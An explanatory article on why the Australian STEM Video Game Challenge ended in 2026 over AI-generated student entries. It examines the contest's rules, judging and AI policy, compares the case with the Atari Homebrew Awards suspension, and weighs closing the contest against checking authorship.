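# The End of the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge over AI-Generated Entries

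## How the Challenge worked and what it allowed

The Australian STEM Video Game Challenge (the Challenge) was a free national contest in which school students designed and built video games. It ended with its 2026 season. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), which ran it, said that generative AI (software that produces text, code, images or sound from a written request) had made it "harder to judge what students made themselves". Parrish (2026) reported this statement in *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop*.

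ACER started the Challenge in 2014 because students, particularly girls and those from disadvantaged backgrounds, were turning away from STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), as it explained in *Australian students are game makers, game players and game changers* (2022). The home page of the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge (2026) lists the aims as engaging students in STEM subjects, helping them develop real-world skills and getting more of them to choose STEM careers. Lisa van Beeck, the project's director, gave another reason in a June 2026 talk to teachers, which the magazine Teacher recorded for *Increasing student engagement through the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge* (2026). She said results from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, suggested that students needed more help applying what they knew to real problems.

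The Challenge was a teaching programme at least as much as a competition. ACER matched it to the Australian Curriculum and supplied a ten-week unit plan with lessons. Winners got a modest prize, a hoodie with artwork from their own game. Until 2025 their games were also shown at PAX Aus, a large games convention in Melbourne. An online showcase replaced the convention display in 2026.

### How many students took part

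The Challenge ran twelve times between 2014 and 2026. It appears to have skipped 2020, because EducationHQ headlined its item on the 2021 registrations *Student game design competition rolls on after one year hiatus*. The Challenge's growth is hard to trace because ACER sometimes counted students, sometimes teams and sometimes games.

Nearly 3,000 students entered in 2019, according to ACER's *Creativity the winner in student video game coding challenge* (2019), and nearly 2,800 in 2021, according to ACER's *Student video game designers scale the challenges* (2021). For 2022, ACER reported only that more than 280 teams had registered, or not much over 1,100 students at four to a team. More than 800 students entered in 2023, a third of them girls (ACER, 2023). ACER's *Stars emerge from the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge* (2024) reports that the number of participants rose by 80% in 2024,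 which would put it above 1,400. The published total for 2025 is 354 games, according to Teacher's *Students excel in video game development* (2025).

The 2021 figure may include students who registered but never finished a game, since ACER wrote only that they "entered the competition". One reason to suspect this is that in 2022 ACER put the number of students who had taken part since 2014 at a little over 2,400, fewer than it had reported for 2019 alone. Unless one of those figures is a mistake, the smaller must cover a narrower group, perhaps students who submitted a game. However, ACER's closing total of more than 16,000 "student participations" fits the larger figures better. If the 2021 figure is accurate, the contest shrank a great deal the following year even if that figure counts registrations, because the 280 teams of 2022 were registrations too. Chatbots cannot explain the drop,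 which came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Student numbers may have fallen a second time in 2025, though by less. New South Wales and Victoria together had 821 students and 298 games in 2024, or about 2.8 students per game. At that rate, just under 1,000 students would have made the 354 games in 2025, noticeably fewer than the year before, although ACER may not have counted the same thing in both years. ACER's closing notice gives the twelve-year total but no figure for 2026.

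The entrants also became younger. Up to 2022 the Challenge was open to students in Years 5 to 12; ACER added Year 4 in 2023 and Year 3 in 2024. By 2025 the largest group was Year 5 (ages ten to eleven), with 295 students.

### Who could enter and what they handed in

In 2026 any Australian citizen or resident in Years 3 to 12 (roughly ages 8 to 18), at school or home-schooled, could enter one game, alone or in a team of up to four. *The challenge* (Australian STEM Video Game Challenge, 2026), ACER's page on that year's format, suggests that teams divide the work into the roles of game designer, visual designer, programmer, storyteller, audio designer and tester. Every game had to take up the year's theme, "Ocean".

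Each team needed an adult mentor to register it, support it and submit its entry. Anyone over 18 with a Working With Children Check, the Australian screening for adults who deal with minors, could be a mentor, and mentors were typically teachers. They did not need to know programming. ACER expected them mostly to encourage students and help them cut ambitious designs down to something they could finish. One teacher could mentor a whole class. *'One of the most rewarding things I've done'* (2025), in the magazine Teacher, introduces the mentor David Jeffery, a teacher aide at West End State School in Brisbane, whose teams won the Scratch category in four of the five contests from 2021 to 2025.

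Mentors were the only adults in the contest in a position to watch the students at work, but ACER did little to have them confirm who made the game. Under the latest official rules of the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge, the mentor and students agree to them by ticking a box at registration, when the game might not yet exist. The mentor does not have to declare later that the students made it.

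Entrants chose among five categories, two of which required a particular tool, either Scratch or Godot. Scratch, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets beginners build programs by dragging and dropping blocks of instructions. Godot is a free, open-source engine for making two- and three-dimensional games. In the open categories, students could use any platform that was free or free for education.

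| Category in 2026 | Finalists | Winning game | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 3–6, Scratch | 5 | Below The Blue | Scratch |
| Years 3–6, open | 5 | Riptide Run | GDevelop |
| Years 7–9, Godot | 5 | Pelagico | Godot |
| Years 7–9, open | 5 | Capture the Ocean | Unity |
| Years 10–12, open | 10 | Tidal Defence (first), Thursday: Fish May Fly (second) | Pygame Zero, Godot |

An entry consisted of a game, its code, a game design document and a screen recording of the game being played. The game had to run in Windows or a web browser, work with a keyboard or mouse, suit a single player and stay within a G (general) classification. It also had to be playable, which ACER defined as allowing a judge to pursue a clear goal for at least a few minutes without getting stuck or confused. The code had to be in a form that judges could read, which counted against platforms such as Roblox and Minecraft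 Education because they hide it. The design document was a written report in which the team explained its ideas, process and sources. The recording had to be one to five minutes long, and ACER wanted it because judges sometimes could not reach the highest levels or might miss important features.

Students could not buy ready-made art or sound. ACER expected them to make at least the main characters and sounds, the important tools and obstacles, and the main backgrounds themselves.

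### From submission to winner

Node Zero, a team from New South Wales, won the Godot category for Years 7 to 9 with its game Pelagico. The team's mentor had until 7 August 2026 to register the team and until 9 September to submit the entry. The students could not change anything after that. If a part was missing, judges would score whatever they could open, but the entry could not reach the finals.

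Volunteers from education, game development and the technology sector judged the entries from 18 September to 11 October. They scored each entry against a rubric and wrote comments for the team. On its training page for judges, ACER called this written feedback the most important part of the process. ACER required every school or club that entered a team to supply at least one judge, and for this round it sought "tech savvy teachers and gaming enthusiasts" who knew at least one of the platforms well.

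The five highest-scoring entries in the category became finalists, as they did in each of the other categories for Years 3 to 9. Years 10 to 12 had ten finalists, which brought the total to 30. Between 19 October and 1 November, each judge on a panel of experienced technology teachers and people from the industry independently scored every finalist again, and the entry with the highest score won. ACER scheduled the announcement for 24 November.

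At both stages the judges worked from the four parts of the entry. The official rules do not provide for an interview with the students or a demonstration in which a team explains its code or changes something on request. Judges' decisions were final and confidential.

ACER had also removed a qualifying round. According to the Challenge's main page for 2024, volunteers first checked that the game ran and "that there is student content in the GDD" (the game design document). A team whose entry failed had one chance to fix it. ACER listed a "simplified judging process" among the changes for 2026, and entries then went straight to scoring. The old check was probably light, since ACER recommended the round to judges with no background in teaching or technology, but it did require somebody to look for student content before scoring began. By 2026 that task had passed to volunteers who were also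 playing the game, reading the code, awarding marks and writing comments.

### What earned marks

There were two sets of rubrics. For Years 3 to 6, the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge's *STEM primary scoring rubric* (2024) gives up to 30 points for the design document and 70 for the game. The game's points divide equally among seven criteria: functionality, visual design, audio, gameplay, technical competency, engagement and use of the theme. For Years 7 to 12, the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge's *STEM secondary scoring rubric* gives the document up to 57 points and the game a stated maximum of 70, over six criteria worth up to 12 each. (Six twelves make 72, so there is either a slip or an unstated adjustment.)

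Programming earned a small share of the marks. Adding the two sheets together gives technical competency 10% of the marks for younger students and a little over 9% for older ones, while the document accounts for 30% and 45% respectively. The phrase "weighted criteria" appears in the official rules, so the true shares may have differed somewhat. Secondary teams earned the top technical mark for visible code that showed sophisticated understanding and an elegant design. The other game criteria covered whether the finished game had bugs, clear goals and cohesive art, and whether it was fun.

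Neither rubric has a criterion for AI or authorship. The closest criterion is originality in art and sound, for which judges gave high marks. A primary team that used only the platform's own graphics got 2 points out of 10 for visual design, while one that made all its own art to suit the theme could get 10. But in practice, "original" on these sheets means that the image did not come from the platform's stock, so an AI-generated image would qualify unless the judge knew where it came from.

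In the design document, students told judges how they had worked. Under the primary rubric, they had to say who did what, how they made their sprites (the movable figures in a game) and sounds, how many people outside the team had tested the game, what they changed afterwards and what they were most proud of. Older students also had to present a timeline and a plan for learning any skills they lacked. Judges scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how comprehensive it was. A team therefore gained marks for describing its process at length, and the scoring did not require judges to check the description against drafts or earlier versions of the game.

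### The rules on AI

Under the 2026 rules, ACER allowed teams to use AI if they carefully referenced it in the design document. Their mentor and any AI policy their school or club had were to guide how they used it. ACER treated AI much like an online tutorial. Teams could take help from it but had to "personalise and acknowledge the content".

The Challenge's 2026 page gives two examples of acceptable AI use: "using small chunks of AI code in large sections of their own coding" and using AI during testing to find and fix bugs. When acknowledging this help, teams were to be specific about what they had used AI for and include screenshots whenever possible. ACER also encouraged them to explain how and why they had modified the AI's output. A student module on the Challenge's website repeats the basic instruction to acknowledge tutorials and AI in the document.

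In effect, entrants could use AI if they disclosed how they used it, with a loose limit on the amount, since ACER never defined a small chunk. It gave no example for pictures, music or the text of the design document, so a student who wanted an AI-made background had to work out from the general demand for original art whether it was allowed. ACER also didn't address paid AI tools, though it barred paid platforms and assets to give all students an equal chance.

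The examples suit a student who asks a chatbot for the few lines that make a character jump and pastes them into their own program. They suit a coding agent much less well. A coding agent is a generative AI system that writes, runs and corrects a whole program with little human help, and in a game built that way, the small chunk of code may be the student's rather than the AI's. A wholly generated entry, which AI produced with little or no work by the student beyond the request, broke the rules on any reading, even if the team disclosed everything, because the AI's code would not be a small part of a larger program the students had written.

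The official rules did not mention AI, but they also required a submission to be "solely the Registrant's original work" and forbade collaboration with any "individual or entity" outside the team. If an AI system counted as an entity, that clause would have prohibited even the bug-finding that ACER expressly permitted, so ACER cannot have meant it that way. Students therefore had to read two documents together, a strict one written with human helpers in mind and a permissive one about AI. ACER could, at its sole discretion, disqualify anyone who broke the official rules.

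ACER's permissive guidance to judges, the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge's *AI and Tutorial Use*, was fairly new. The Challenge's *Official rules* for 2024 do not mention AI, and neither does that year's main page, which was current in July 2024, some twenty months after ChatGPT appeared. *AI and Tutorial Use* has no date, but it quotes the official rules with the term "Game Engine", as they stood in 2024, while the latest version has "Game Platform". ACER therefore most likely introduced the AI rules for the 2025 contest, or possibly during the judging of the 2024 one, so they lasted two or three seasons.

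### What ACER told its judges

In the same guidance, ACER gave judges the AI rules in almost the same words that students saw. It also gave them questions to consider if an entry worried them, such as whether the content showed critical thinking, analysis and reflection, whether the design document had passages of personal insight or ideas that an AI tool would be unlikely to produce, and whether the voice was consistent throughout, since a sudden change might indicate AI. ACER cautioned judges not to underestimate how well primary students can write about something they love. Whether these signs can distinguish students' work from AI output is a question for evidence, but they apply only to prose. ACER offered judges nothing comparable for the code, art or sound, which make up most of the work of creating a game.

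The advice on tutorials and borrowed games was more practical. A team could start from a tutorial, or from a game that was free for public use on its platform, as long as it made the result its own with, say, a new main character, extra obstacles or its own audio, and gave the details in its document. Straight copies of tutorials were not allowed. If a game mixed borrowed levels with modified ones, judges were to score only the modified ones. This approach works because a judge can find the original and compare it with the entry, but with AI there is usually no original to find.

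ACER admitted that it was "difficult to give a definitive answer" on how any of this should affect marks. It asked judges to give students the benefit of the doubt, assume good faith, and let evidence of learning guide the score. Its reasons were that the contest was free and that many entrants had never attempted anything as big as a video game. This is sensible advice for judging a ten-year-old's work, but it also meant that an entry had to look very suspicious before a volunteer would mark it down.

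Even then, ACER wanted the response to be gentle so that teams would stay interested in STEM and know what to do next time. In its sample comment for a doubtful design document, ACER praises the structure and grammar, says that the text "seems to lack your personal thoughts", asks how the team solved its problems, and reminds the team to reference any AI tools, tutorials or free games. The comment contains no accusation or penalty. For tutorials, judges were also to alert ACER staff if they found no evidence that the student had applied any learned skills. The AI guidance has no such instruction.

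## The announcement of November 2026

Until the judging was over, ACER ran the 2026 season much like any other. It had announced the theme a year ahead, on the day Teacher published the 2025 winners, and had changed the rules so that teams could submit a game early and keep editing it. When the editors of Teacher posted van Beeck's June 2026 talk from the EDUtech conference in Sydney, they told readers that it was "not too late to sign up" before registration closed on 7 August. In an undated feature, ACER also recommended the Challenge to policymakers and researchers as a practical example of how schools can build STEM skills.

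Entries closed on 9 September, and the finals judges were due to finish on 1 November. The following week, a Reddit user reported an email announcing the end of the contest after twelve years. Press coverage began on Tuesday 10 November with PC Gamer's *Educational game dev program cancelled because students were submitting games*, which included ACER's confirmation that AI was the reason. Parrish's article for the games site Kotaku appeared the same day. German, Polish and Japanese sites followed on 11 November, and the technology forum Slashdot on 14 November.

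It is not known when ACER decided to close the contest, but it was more likely between August and early November, when the judges were working through the entries. ACER may have decided by June and kept quiet to avoid discouraging students who had already started, but it would then have had little reason to recruit new teams.

### The last winners

The online winners' event due on 24 November evidently went ahead in some form, because the home page of the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge (2026) now lists the winners, each with a gameplay video and a design document. The list is undated, so it does not show whether ACER held the event on that date.

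Teams from New South Wales took three of the six places: Node Zero; MAJic Trio, which made Tidal Defence; and The Subnauticals, which made Below The Blue. OverGamesByNow, from Victoria, made Capture the Ocean, and CMR4, from Western Australia, made Riptide Run. Lobster & Fish, the Queensland team that made Thursday: Fish May Fly, had also come second in 2025, with a game about a stranded cat.

ACER therefore found a winner in every category. The judges could still rank the entries despite any trouble AI caused them, but this does not prove that the games were the students' own work.

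### Who broke the news

Reports differ on who wrote the first Reddit post. PC Gamer described its author as someone claiming to be a judge, while Parrish described a parent whose child had entered regularly. Parrish linked to a thread called "A sad day for aspiring young game developers". The Japanese journalist 稲川 (2026) linked to the same thread in *学生がAIだけでゲームを制作し提出。12年続いた海外のゲーム開発コンテスト、審査困難により終了へ* and wrote that its author had received the email.

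Both descriptions are probably right. Parents could be mentors, and every school or club had to supply a judge, so a parent who had been involved for several years could easily have been a judge. PC Gamer also called a second Reddit user "another" self-proclaimed judge, which fits if the first had also claimed to be one. But the poster is anonymous, and nobody has confirmed either role.

The poster, a parent, wrote that their teenage son and his friends had entered the contest for several years. The friends met regularly to discuss ideas and work on a shared project, which gave them a goal outside school, confidence and a sense of belonging to a wider community. The son was "visibly gutted" by the news, and to the parent it felt as if "part of his identity had been destroyed". The parent accepted that adults have to adapt to an unfair world but objected that "the victims this time are children".

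This is the only detailed account from an entrant's household in the coverage, but it describes one family's experience, and a family that returned year after year was bound to value the contest more than most. The parent missed the months of work with friends that the contest gave them a reason to do, rather than the prizes.

### What ACER said

Cathy Zemaitis, head of ACER's Student Learning and Progress division, explained the decision in a statement to PC Gamer. She blamed the "rapid and complex rise of generative AI in game development", which she said had made students' own work harder to judge and had moved the program "away from its original purpose".

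These are two different complaints, and a contest could suffer from either one alone. Suppose every team had fully disclosed its AI use, but AI had done most of the programming. Judges would have known what the students had made, but a contest meant to interest children in technology might still have lost its point. If instead nearly all the students had done their own work and a few had hidden their use of AI, the contest would have served its purpose for most of them, but the judges could not have trusted the results. Better checks on authorship would help in the second case but do little in the first. Zemaitis did not say which problem mattered more to ACER.

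Zemaitis also did not spell out the original purpose. PC Format's *To koniec prestiżowego konkursu dla młodych twórców gier* (2026) interpreted it as learning to code, design and think creatively without help. That is a reasonable guess, but ACER's published aims were broader. In the passages the press quoted, Zemaitis did not accuse any student of cheating or mention wholly AI-generated entries.

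On the home page of the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge, ACER gave no reason for the closure. It thanked participants and promised to keep the teaching materials online until the end of the first school term of 2027. It also pointed secondary teachers to the International Mathematical Modeling Challenge, in which students apply mathematics to real-world problems, but suggested no alternative for primary schools.

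ACER did not plan to replace the contest or rewrite its AI rules. Ernicke reported in *Zu viel KI*, an article for the German site ComputerBase, that Zemaitis had ruled out changing the rules. 稲川 reported more narrowly that ACER had no plans to adapt the rules towards game development with generative AI, or to consider an alternative event. Both relied on PC Gamer's article. If the narrower version is accurate, Zemaitis was rejecting a contest open to AI, and her answer leaves open whether ACER ever considered stricter rules or an authorship check such as an interview.

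### What people on Reddit reported

The claim that students submitted games made entirely by AI comes from Reddit. PC Gamer's article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Australian STEM Videogame Challenge Canceled Due To AI* (2026), attributes it to the second self-proclaimed judge, who said the problem went beyond the use of AI itself and that "some students just completely generate their games with AI".

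The user 稲川 gave more of what appears to be the same account, naming AI-generated entries as the main reason for the closure. The user wrote that it was very hard to tell which games were generated, and that judges could hardly give a game zero points, especially when the games industry was itself moving towards AI.

Parts of this fit ACER's guidance to its judges. Under the scoring rubrics and the advice to give students the benefit of the doubt, a volunteer who suspected that AI had made a whole game had no obvious way to mark it down. Someone who had judged the contest would have known that frustration, but a well-informed outsider could also have described it, because ACER's rules and judging guidance were on its website.

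The account also does not explain how the judge knew that some students had submitted generated games if such games were so hard to recognise. Perhaps a few teams admitted it in their design documents, or a few games were obviously generated and only the rest were in doubt. Either way, "some" could mean three entries or a hundred. Ernicke noted that ACER had published no figures and that nobody had independently confirmed the account. PC Format wrote that several supposed judges had described the problem, but the coverage quotes only one person on wholly generated entries.

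The post is even weaker evidence of why ACER closed the contest, because a volunteer judge sees a batch of entries but has no special insight into the organiser's deliberations.

Other users argued over whether the students had done anything wrong. A few said the students had merely used the newest tools, which were becoming standard in the industry. According to 稲川, most replied that the contest existed to teach basic skills, so students should make and improve their games themselves even if AI could do it better.

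### What the headlines added

In its headline, PC Gamer combined ACER's statement with the Reddit account, reporting that the program ended because students were submitting games made entirely with AI. ACER had confirmed only that AI was the reason. It may well have meant wholly generated entries, which would explain both of its complaints. But a large number of entries in which students used AI for much of the code and art without disclosing it would also explain them, and that problem would have different remedies.

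The claim grew stronger as other writers repeated it. Parrish wrote that AI-generated "slop", a dismissive term for low-quality AI output, had overrun the entries, under a headline about "kids" who "kept submitting" it. She put much of the blame on adults for making generative AI seem normal. PC Format blamed the contest's end partly on participants' laziness in its headline, and wrote that fair assessment had become impossible, where Zemaitis had said "harder". By 25 November, Chalk (2026) took the cause for granted in the headline of *AI kills another coding competition*, which reported the end of the Atari Homebrew Awards.

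Articles in four languages covered the announcement, but they all rely on one statement by ACER and one discussion on Reddit, so they are not strong confirmation. No reporter appears to have spoken to a named judge, mentor or student.

### Other possible causes

ACER cited only AI as its reason for closing the contest. An organisation may have several reasons for closing a free contest and give only the most presentable, so other explanations are worth considering, though there is little evidence for them.

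The Reddit user who reported the generated games also guessed that money was short, reasoning that governments cut children's projects first when budgets tighten. ACER said in 2019 that its charitable arm, the ACER Foundation, managed the contest and that ACER underwrote the foundation. If that was still true in 2026, a government cut would have affected the Challenge only through ACER's own finances. Moving the winners' showcase from the PAX Aus convention to the internet probably saved some money, but it is weak evidence of financial trouble. Comms Room's *Students ‘scale’ the challenges for video game design competition* (2021) reports that ACER also held an online showcase in 2021, when PAX Aus itself took place online.

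There is no sign that sponsors had left. The Challenge's home page still had places for platinum and prize sponsors in 2026, and ACER named one prize sponsor, the game studio MiniMega, when it advertised a webinar about the contest. The winners' prize was a hoodie, so ACER could probably have managed without a prize sponsor. Losing a larger backer would have mattered more, but nobody has reported such a loss.

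Falling entry numbers are a more plausible explanation. Teacher's *Students construct winning video games for national STEM challenge* (2023) counts 284 teams in 2023, and Teacher's *Inspiring future digital problem solvers through a national STEM challenge* (2024) counts 518 entries from 1,470 students in 2024. Entries then fell by almost a third, to 354 games in 2025. A further fall in 2026 might have made the contest hard to justify, but ACER has not published that year's figure. The 2025 total was still a quarter higher than the 2023 total, and after 2023 ACER continued the contest and opened it to younger children.

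The same figures give some reason to doubt that AI overran the contest. The number of entries fell in 2025, when one would expect a rise if generating a game had become an easy way to enter. The share of generated games could still have grown, and coding agents improved a good deal between the 2025 and 2026 deadlines, so the missing figure for 2026 would help here too.

A shortage of volunteers has the most circumstantial support. ACER required schools and clubs to supply judges, appealed for more on the challenge's page, and had dropped the qualifying round. In 2026 the first-round judges had 24 days to play, score and comment on every game. ACER has not said how many judges it had or needed, so none of this proves a shortage. But a shortage and ACER's own explanation could both be true. To check whether a ten-year-old wrote a program, someone has to read the code closely, compare it with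 the design document and perhaps talk to the child. The contest depended on volunteers, and doing this for several hundred entries would have taken many more hours of their time.

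## The case for closing the contest

ACER explained its decision in one sentence, so anyone defending the decision has to supply most of the argument. The table sets out the strongest version of the argument and shows how much of it ACER stated.

| Step in the argument | Did ACER say it? |
|---|---|
| A prize or a judge's comment helps students only if it responds to work they did | No, this is a reconstruction |
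| Judges who see only the finished entry struggle to tell who did the work | Yes: ACER said judging had become "harder" |
| Requiring teams to disclose AI use does not help, because only honest teams comply | No, this is a reconstruction |
| Volunteers cannot investigate, and a wrong accusation harms a child | In part: ACER told judges to assume good faith, but did not give this as a reason for closing |
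| A contest in this position has lost its purpose and should end | Yes: ACER said the program had moved "away from its original purpose" |

### From authorship to closure

Who wrote the code mattered to ACER, though it need not matter to a publisher buying a game, because the judges' comments were only useful to students who had made the design and coding choices themselves. David Jeffery, the Brisbane mentor, told Teacher that the feedback meant a lot to every team at West End State School because the judges "recognised the amount of work the teams had done". A student who had typed one request into a coding agent could gain little from that praise, or from advice on improving code they had never read.

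The judges had to determine authorship from the entry alone. Readable code and a long written report used to be fair evidence, because faking them took nearly as much work as making the game. A coding agent can now write both in one session, and the recording shows only that the game runs.

ACER relied on its disclosure rule to fill the gap. Suppose three teams enter the same category. The first writes all its own code. The second has a chatbot write the code that makes the character jump, and reports this with screenshots, as ACER asked. The third generates the whole game with AI and doesn't report it. The Australian STEM Video Game Challenge told judges that scores could reflect how much less effort and learning it takes to modify an existing game than to build one from scratch. A judge who applied the same reasoning to AI would mark down the second team but not the third, because only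 the second disclosed its AI use. The first team is also at a disadvantage, because most of the marks are for the finished game and a game made with AI may be more polished.

Students have a reason to hide their use of AI if they suspect that admitting it will lose them marks, whether or not judges actually penalise disclosure. Teams also gain more by hiding it as coding agents become more capable. Nobody has shown that judges did penalise disclosure, and ACER's advice on marking was vague enough that many may not have.

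Adults have faced the same temptation. The Indie Game Awards banned generative AI but relied on developers to declare whether they had used it. In December 2025 the organisers took back two prizes, including Game of the Year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. Kotaku reported that the reason was an allegation that the studio, Sandfall Interactive, had not been honest about AI when it submitted the game. The allegation came out after the ceremony and concerned a very famous game, and hardly anyone would examine a Year 6 student's ocean game so closely.

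A judge who had doubts about an entry could not ask the student directly. The mentor was the team's point of contact with the contest, according to the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge, so a question would have had to go through ACER and then the mentor, who might not have watched the work or might have helped with it too much. Some judges were also teachers whose own schools had teams in the contest, which would have made an accusation awkward.

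Judges are most likely to suspect a student whose game is unusually good for their age. If that student is innocent, an accusation could put them off the subjects the contest was meant to promote. Missing an AI-generated game does less harm, because ACER loses only a hoodie and a place in the finals. A sensible judge will therefore let most doubtful entries through, and if this happens every year, the contest will gradually fill up with them.

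New South Wales shared ACER's concern about unsupervised work. The state has restricted take-home school assessments, partly to protect the Higher School Certificate, its school-leaving qualification, as Information Age reported in *NSW restricts take-home assessments over AI fears* (2026). ACER could end its contest, but the state has to keep assessing students, so it had to change how it did so.

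That freedom does not show that stopping the contest was right. To justify closure, a defender of ACER must also assume that generated entries were common enough to matter and that ACER could not have afforded any check that would have caught them. ACER has published no evidence for either assumption.

### The Atari Homebrew Awards

Another organiser gave much the same reasoning, at greater length, two weeks after ACER's decision became news. The Atari Homebrew Awards honour new amateur games for old Atari machines. They began in February 2019 with ten categories, all for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, and had 31 by the eighth ceremony in February 2026. On 23 November 2026 their organiser, who goes by James and hosts the livestream ZeroPage Homebrew, announced on the AtariAge forum that the ninth ceremony, planned for 27 February 2027, would not take place. These details come from Rétrologie's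 *Atari Homebrew Awards suspendus face aux jeux faits par IA* (2026).

Developers do not enter the Atari Homebrew Awards, although some press reports refer to "submissions". ZeroPage Homebrew explained in *Atari Homebrew Awards History + FAQ* (2023) that the organisers consider every eligible game released during the calendar year. A nomination committee, whose members may have to evaluate hundreds of games, draws up the shortlists, and the public then votes. Some categories reward effort or difficulty, and such prizes make little sense if a machine did the difficult part. One category is for games that fit into four kilobytes of memory, and another is for unfinished games, because a game can take years and James wanted to encourage developers along the way.

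During 2026, developers began to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to write entire games. McFerran's *'I Saw No Path Forward'* (2026) quotes James as writing that these models could now create full games "without writing a single line of code". Some developers were releasing several games a week. ケシノ's *ゲーム開発におけるAIの線引きなどが壁に* (2026) reports that, after James devoted a livestream to AI, the great majority of developers turned out to be using it in some way. Some had only used it to test their games, while others had not typed any code at all.

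James wanted to give awards "only to humans who coded their own games", according to GamesRadar+'s *"Flood of new AI games" kills retro homebrew competition*. He considered and rejected three rules that might have achieved this or made it unnecessary.

### Excluding all AI

A total ban would have disqualified talented programmers who may have used AI only for repetitive chores such as data entry. Since most developers now used some AI, James would have had to exclude many of the people the awards were meant to honour.

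This reason is weaker for the Challenge. Students made games for it for years before ChatGPT existed, and a child who has to find bugs unaided loses a convenience but may learn more. ACER could have announced a ban a year ahead, along with the theme, so nobody would have lost work they had already done.

A total ban on AI would have been hard to enforce. ACER would still have depended on students to be honest, and a ban would have given more of them something to hide, including those who had only asked a chatbot why their program crashed. AI is also becoming harder to avoid altogether because game engines now include it, so a student could break the ban by clicking a button in the engine. 稲川 mentions Unreal Canvas, a tool in a preview version of the Unreal Engine that generates images and ideas for 3D material from a scene in progress.

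### Admitting everything

Accepting every game would have removed the need to measure or declare AI use, but games that AI had produced in days would have competed with games that people had coded by hand over many months. Tagliaferri reports in *Gli Atari Homebrew Awards sono stati sospesi per i troppi giochi* that James expected complaints about this and thought they would be fair. He also had no interest in rewarding the output of a language model, however good the game.

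At the Challenge, this rule would have removed the reason to conceal AI use. But it would have worsened the problem behind ACER's other complaint, because the contest was meant to give students practice in making games. Parrish doubts that students can develop real-world skills with AI tools before they have learned the basics of game development. If she is right, a contest open to AI would have been easy to judge but of little use to beginners. Whether she is right depends on evidence about learning.

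James had often split categories to keep the competition fair, but a separate category for AI-made games would have depended on information that some developers were withholding. A developer who had used AI and wanted a prize for hand coding would have had every reason to enter the wrong category. James had earlier separated original games from ports, which are versions of existing games for another machine, because nostalgia might sway the voters. That split didn't depend on developers' honesty, because anyone can see that a game is a port.

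### Setting a threshold

The remaining option was to allow AI up to some limit. James objected that there was "no standard of reporting or calculating how much AI was used". Some developers had been open with him, others were vague, and a few would not answer even when he asked several times. He also feared that any line he drew would alienate the people on the wrong side of it. He considered detection software unreliable, and he worried that people judging by eye would make mistakes and start witch hunts. Gach makes the same point about honest work being wrongly judged AI-made in *Atari Homebrew Awards Canceled Over Torrent Of AI Games* (2026).

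ACER had already tried a threshold with its rule on small chunks of AI code. It could have replaced "small" with a number, say 10% of the code, but that would have measured how much the AI wrote rather than how much the student learned. A student who has AI type out 300 lines of level layouts has skipped some tedious work, while one who has it write the 30 lines that detect when two objects collide may have skipped the hardest idea in the game. The second student would pass the 10% test more easily despite having learned less.

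James's reasoning therefore most strongly supports ACER's rejection of a threshold for AI use, since thresholds failed at both events because neither could measure that use. It lends less support to rejecting a total ban, because James mainly objected that he would lose good programmers, while ACER was trying to produce new ones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

James's complaint that people would not tell him what they had done does not apply to ACER's contest. He had no entry process and was assessing games that people had released for their own reasons, so a developer who ignored his questions had broken no rule. ACER's entrants had registered, agreed to official rules and named a responsible adult. ACER could have required them, as a condition of entry, to answer questions about their game, and disqualified any team that refused.

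The entrants' age supports ACER's decision. An adult wrongly accused on a forum can argue back in public and will probably keep making games, but a nine-year-old might do neither. ACER had more power than James to ask questions, but also more reason to use it carefully.

The two events also differed in purpose. James's awards recognise craft, so their value depends heavily on the right people winning. The Challenge was mainly meant to teach, and a student who spent ten weeks building a game had learned from it regardless of who won. Uncertainty about authorship should therefore have troubled ACER less, provided that most students were still doing the work. If most were not, ACER had the bigger problem, because its contest was failing to teach them.

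James only suspended the awards and hopes to bring them back in the coming years once things settle. His livestream continues, so developers can still have their games played in front of an audience. ACER closed the Challenge for good, although nothing in the argument for closure rules out a pause. The best defence of permanent closure is that AI systems keep improving, so waiting was unlikely to make students' work easier to recognise. But a pause would have done little harm and would have given ACER time to see what worked at other contests.

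### The students who followed the rules

The parent who wrote on Reddit raised the most serious objection, that ACER took the contest away from honest students because of what others had done. A school that caught a few students cheating in an exam would not normally abolish the exam.

A defender of ACER can reply that honest students were already losing out. Under the disclosure rule they competed against teams that hid their use of AI, and an honest team that won could not prove it deserved to. Its best work would also attract the most suspicion. Had ACER continued, it would have been asking children to put months of effort into a competition whose results it did not trust, and the honest ones would have been hurt most. On this view, ACER closed the contest because it could no longer deliver what it offered, not to punish students, and it finished judging the 2026 entries first.

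This is a good reply about prizes. Places in the finals were limited, so every generated game that got one pushed out a team that had done its own work. But a judge's comments on a student's game are just as useful to that student if another team has cheated, and the generated entry wastes only the time of the volunteer who reads it. The parent's son and his friends could also have kept meeting to plan their game whatever other teams did, as long as they had a contest to enter. Jeffery said that his 2025 winners, the KitKatz, became so absorbed in making *Meowtastic Expedition* that they "kind of forgot about the competition side of things".

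ACER told judges that written feedback was the most important part of their work. The argument from authorship is therefore a strong reason for ACER to stop naming winners, but a much weaker reason to stop inviting students to make games and giving feedback on them.

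## The case for keeping it and checking authorship

Someone who wanted to keep the Challenge could accept that judges can no longer tell who made a game just by looking at the finished version. They could still argue that judges might have learned enough to keep naming winners if they had talked to the teams or seen the games at earlier stages.

Hardly anyone has argued for keeping the Challenge and checking authorship. The parent on Reddit mourned the contest but did not suggest how to repair it. Parrish went no further than calling it "a valuable opportunity for the next generation to develop a skill". Most of the Reddit users whom 稲川 summarised wanted students to do their own work, but nobody in the coverage proposed a way to check that they had. The case therefore has to come from people who study assessment, most of whom work in universities.

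### Changing the task instead of the rule

In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) advised universities on behalf of TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator. They wrote that detecting AI use with certainty was "all but impossible", which left universities three options: allow AI within set limits, design tasks in which AI makes no difference to what students have to show, or supervise students directly. They warned that setting limits rarely works, because allowing any AI use in effect allows AI to do the whole task.

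ACER had set limits, including a rule on small chunks of code. If the Reddit account of wholly generated entries is accurate, that rule failed in the way predicted in the advice. Fabienne van der Kleij, one of the many contributors to the advice, worked at ACER, but the people who ran the Challenge may not have read it.
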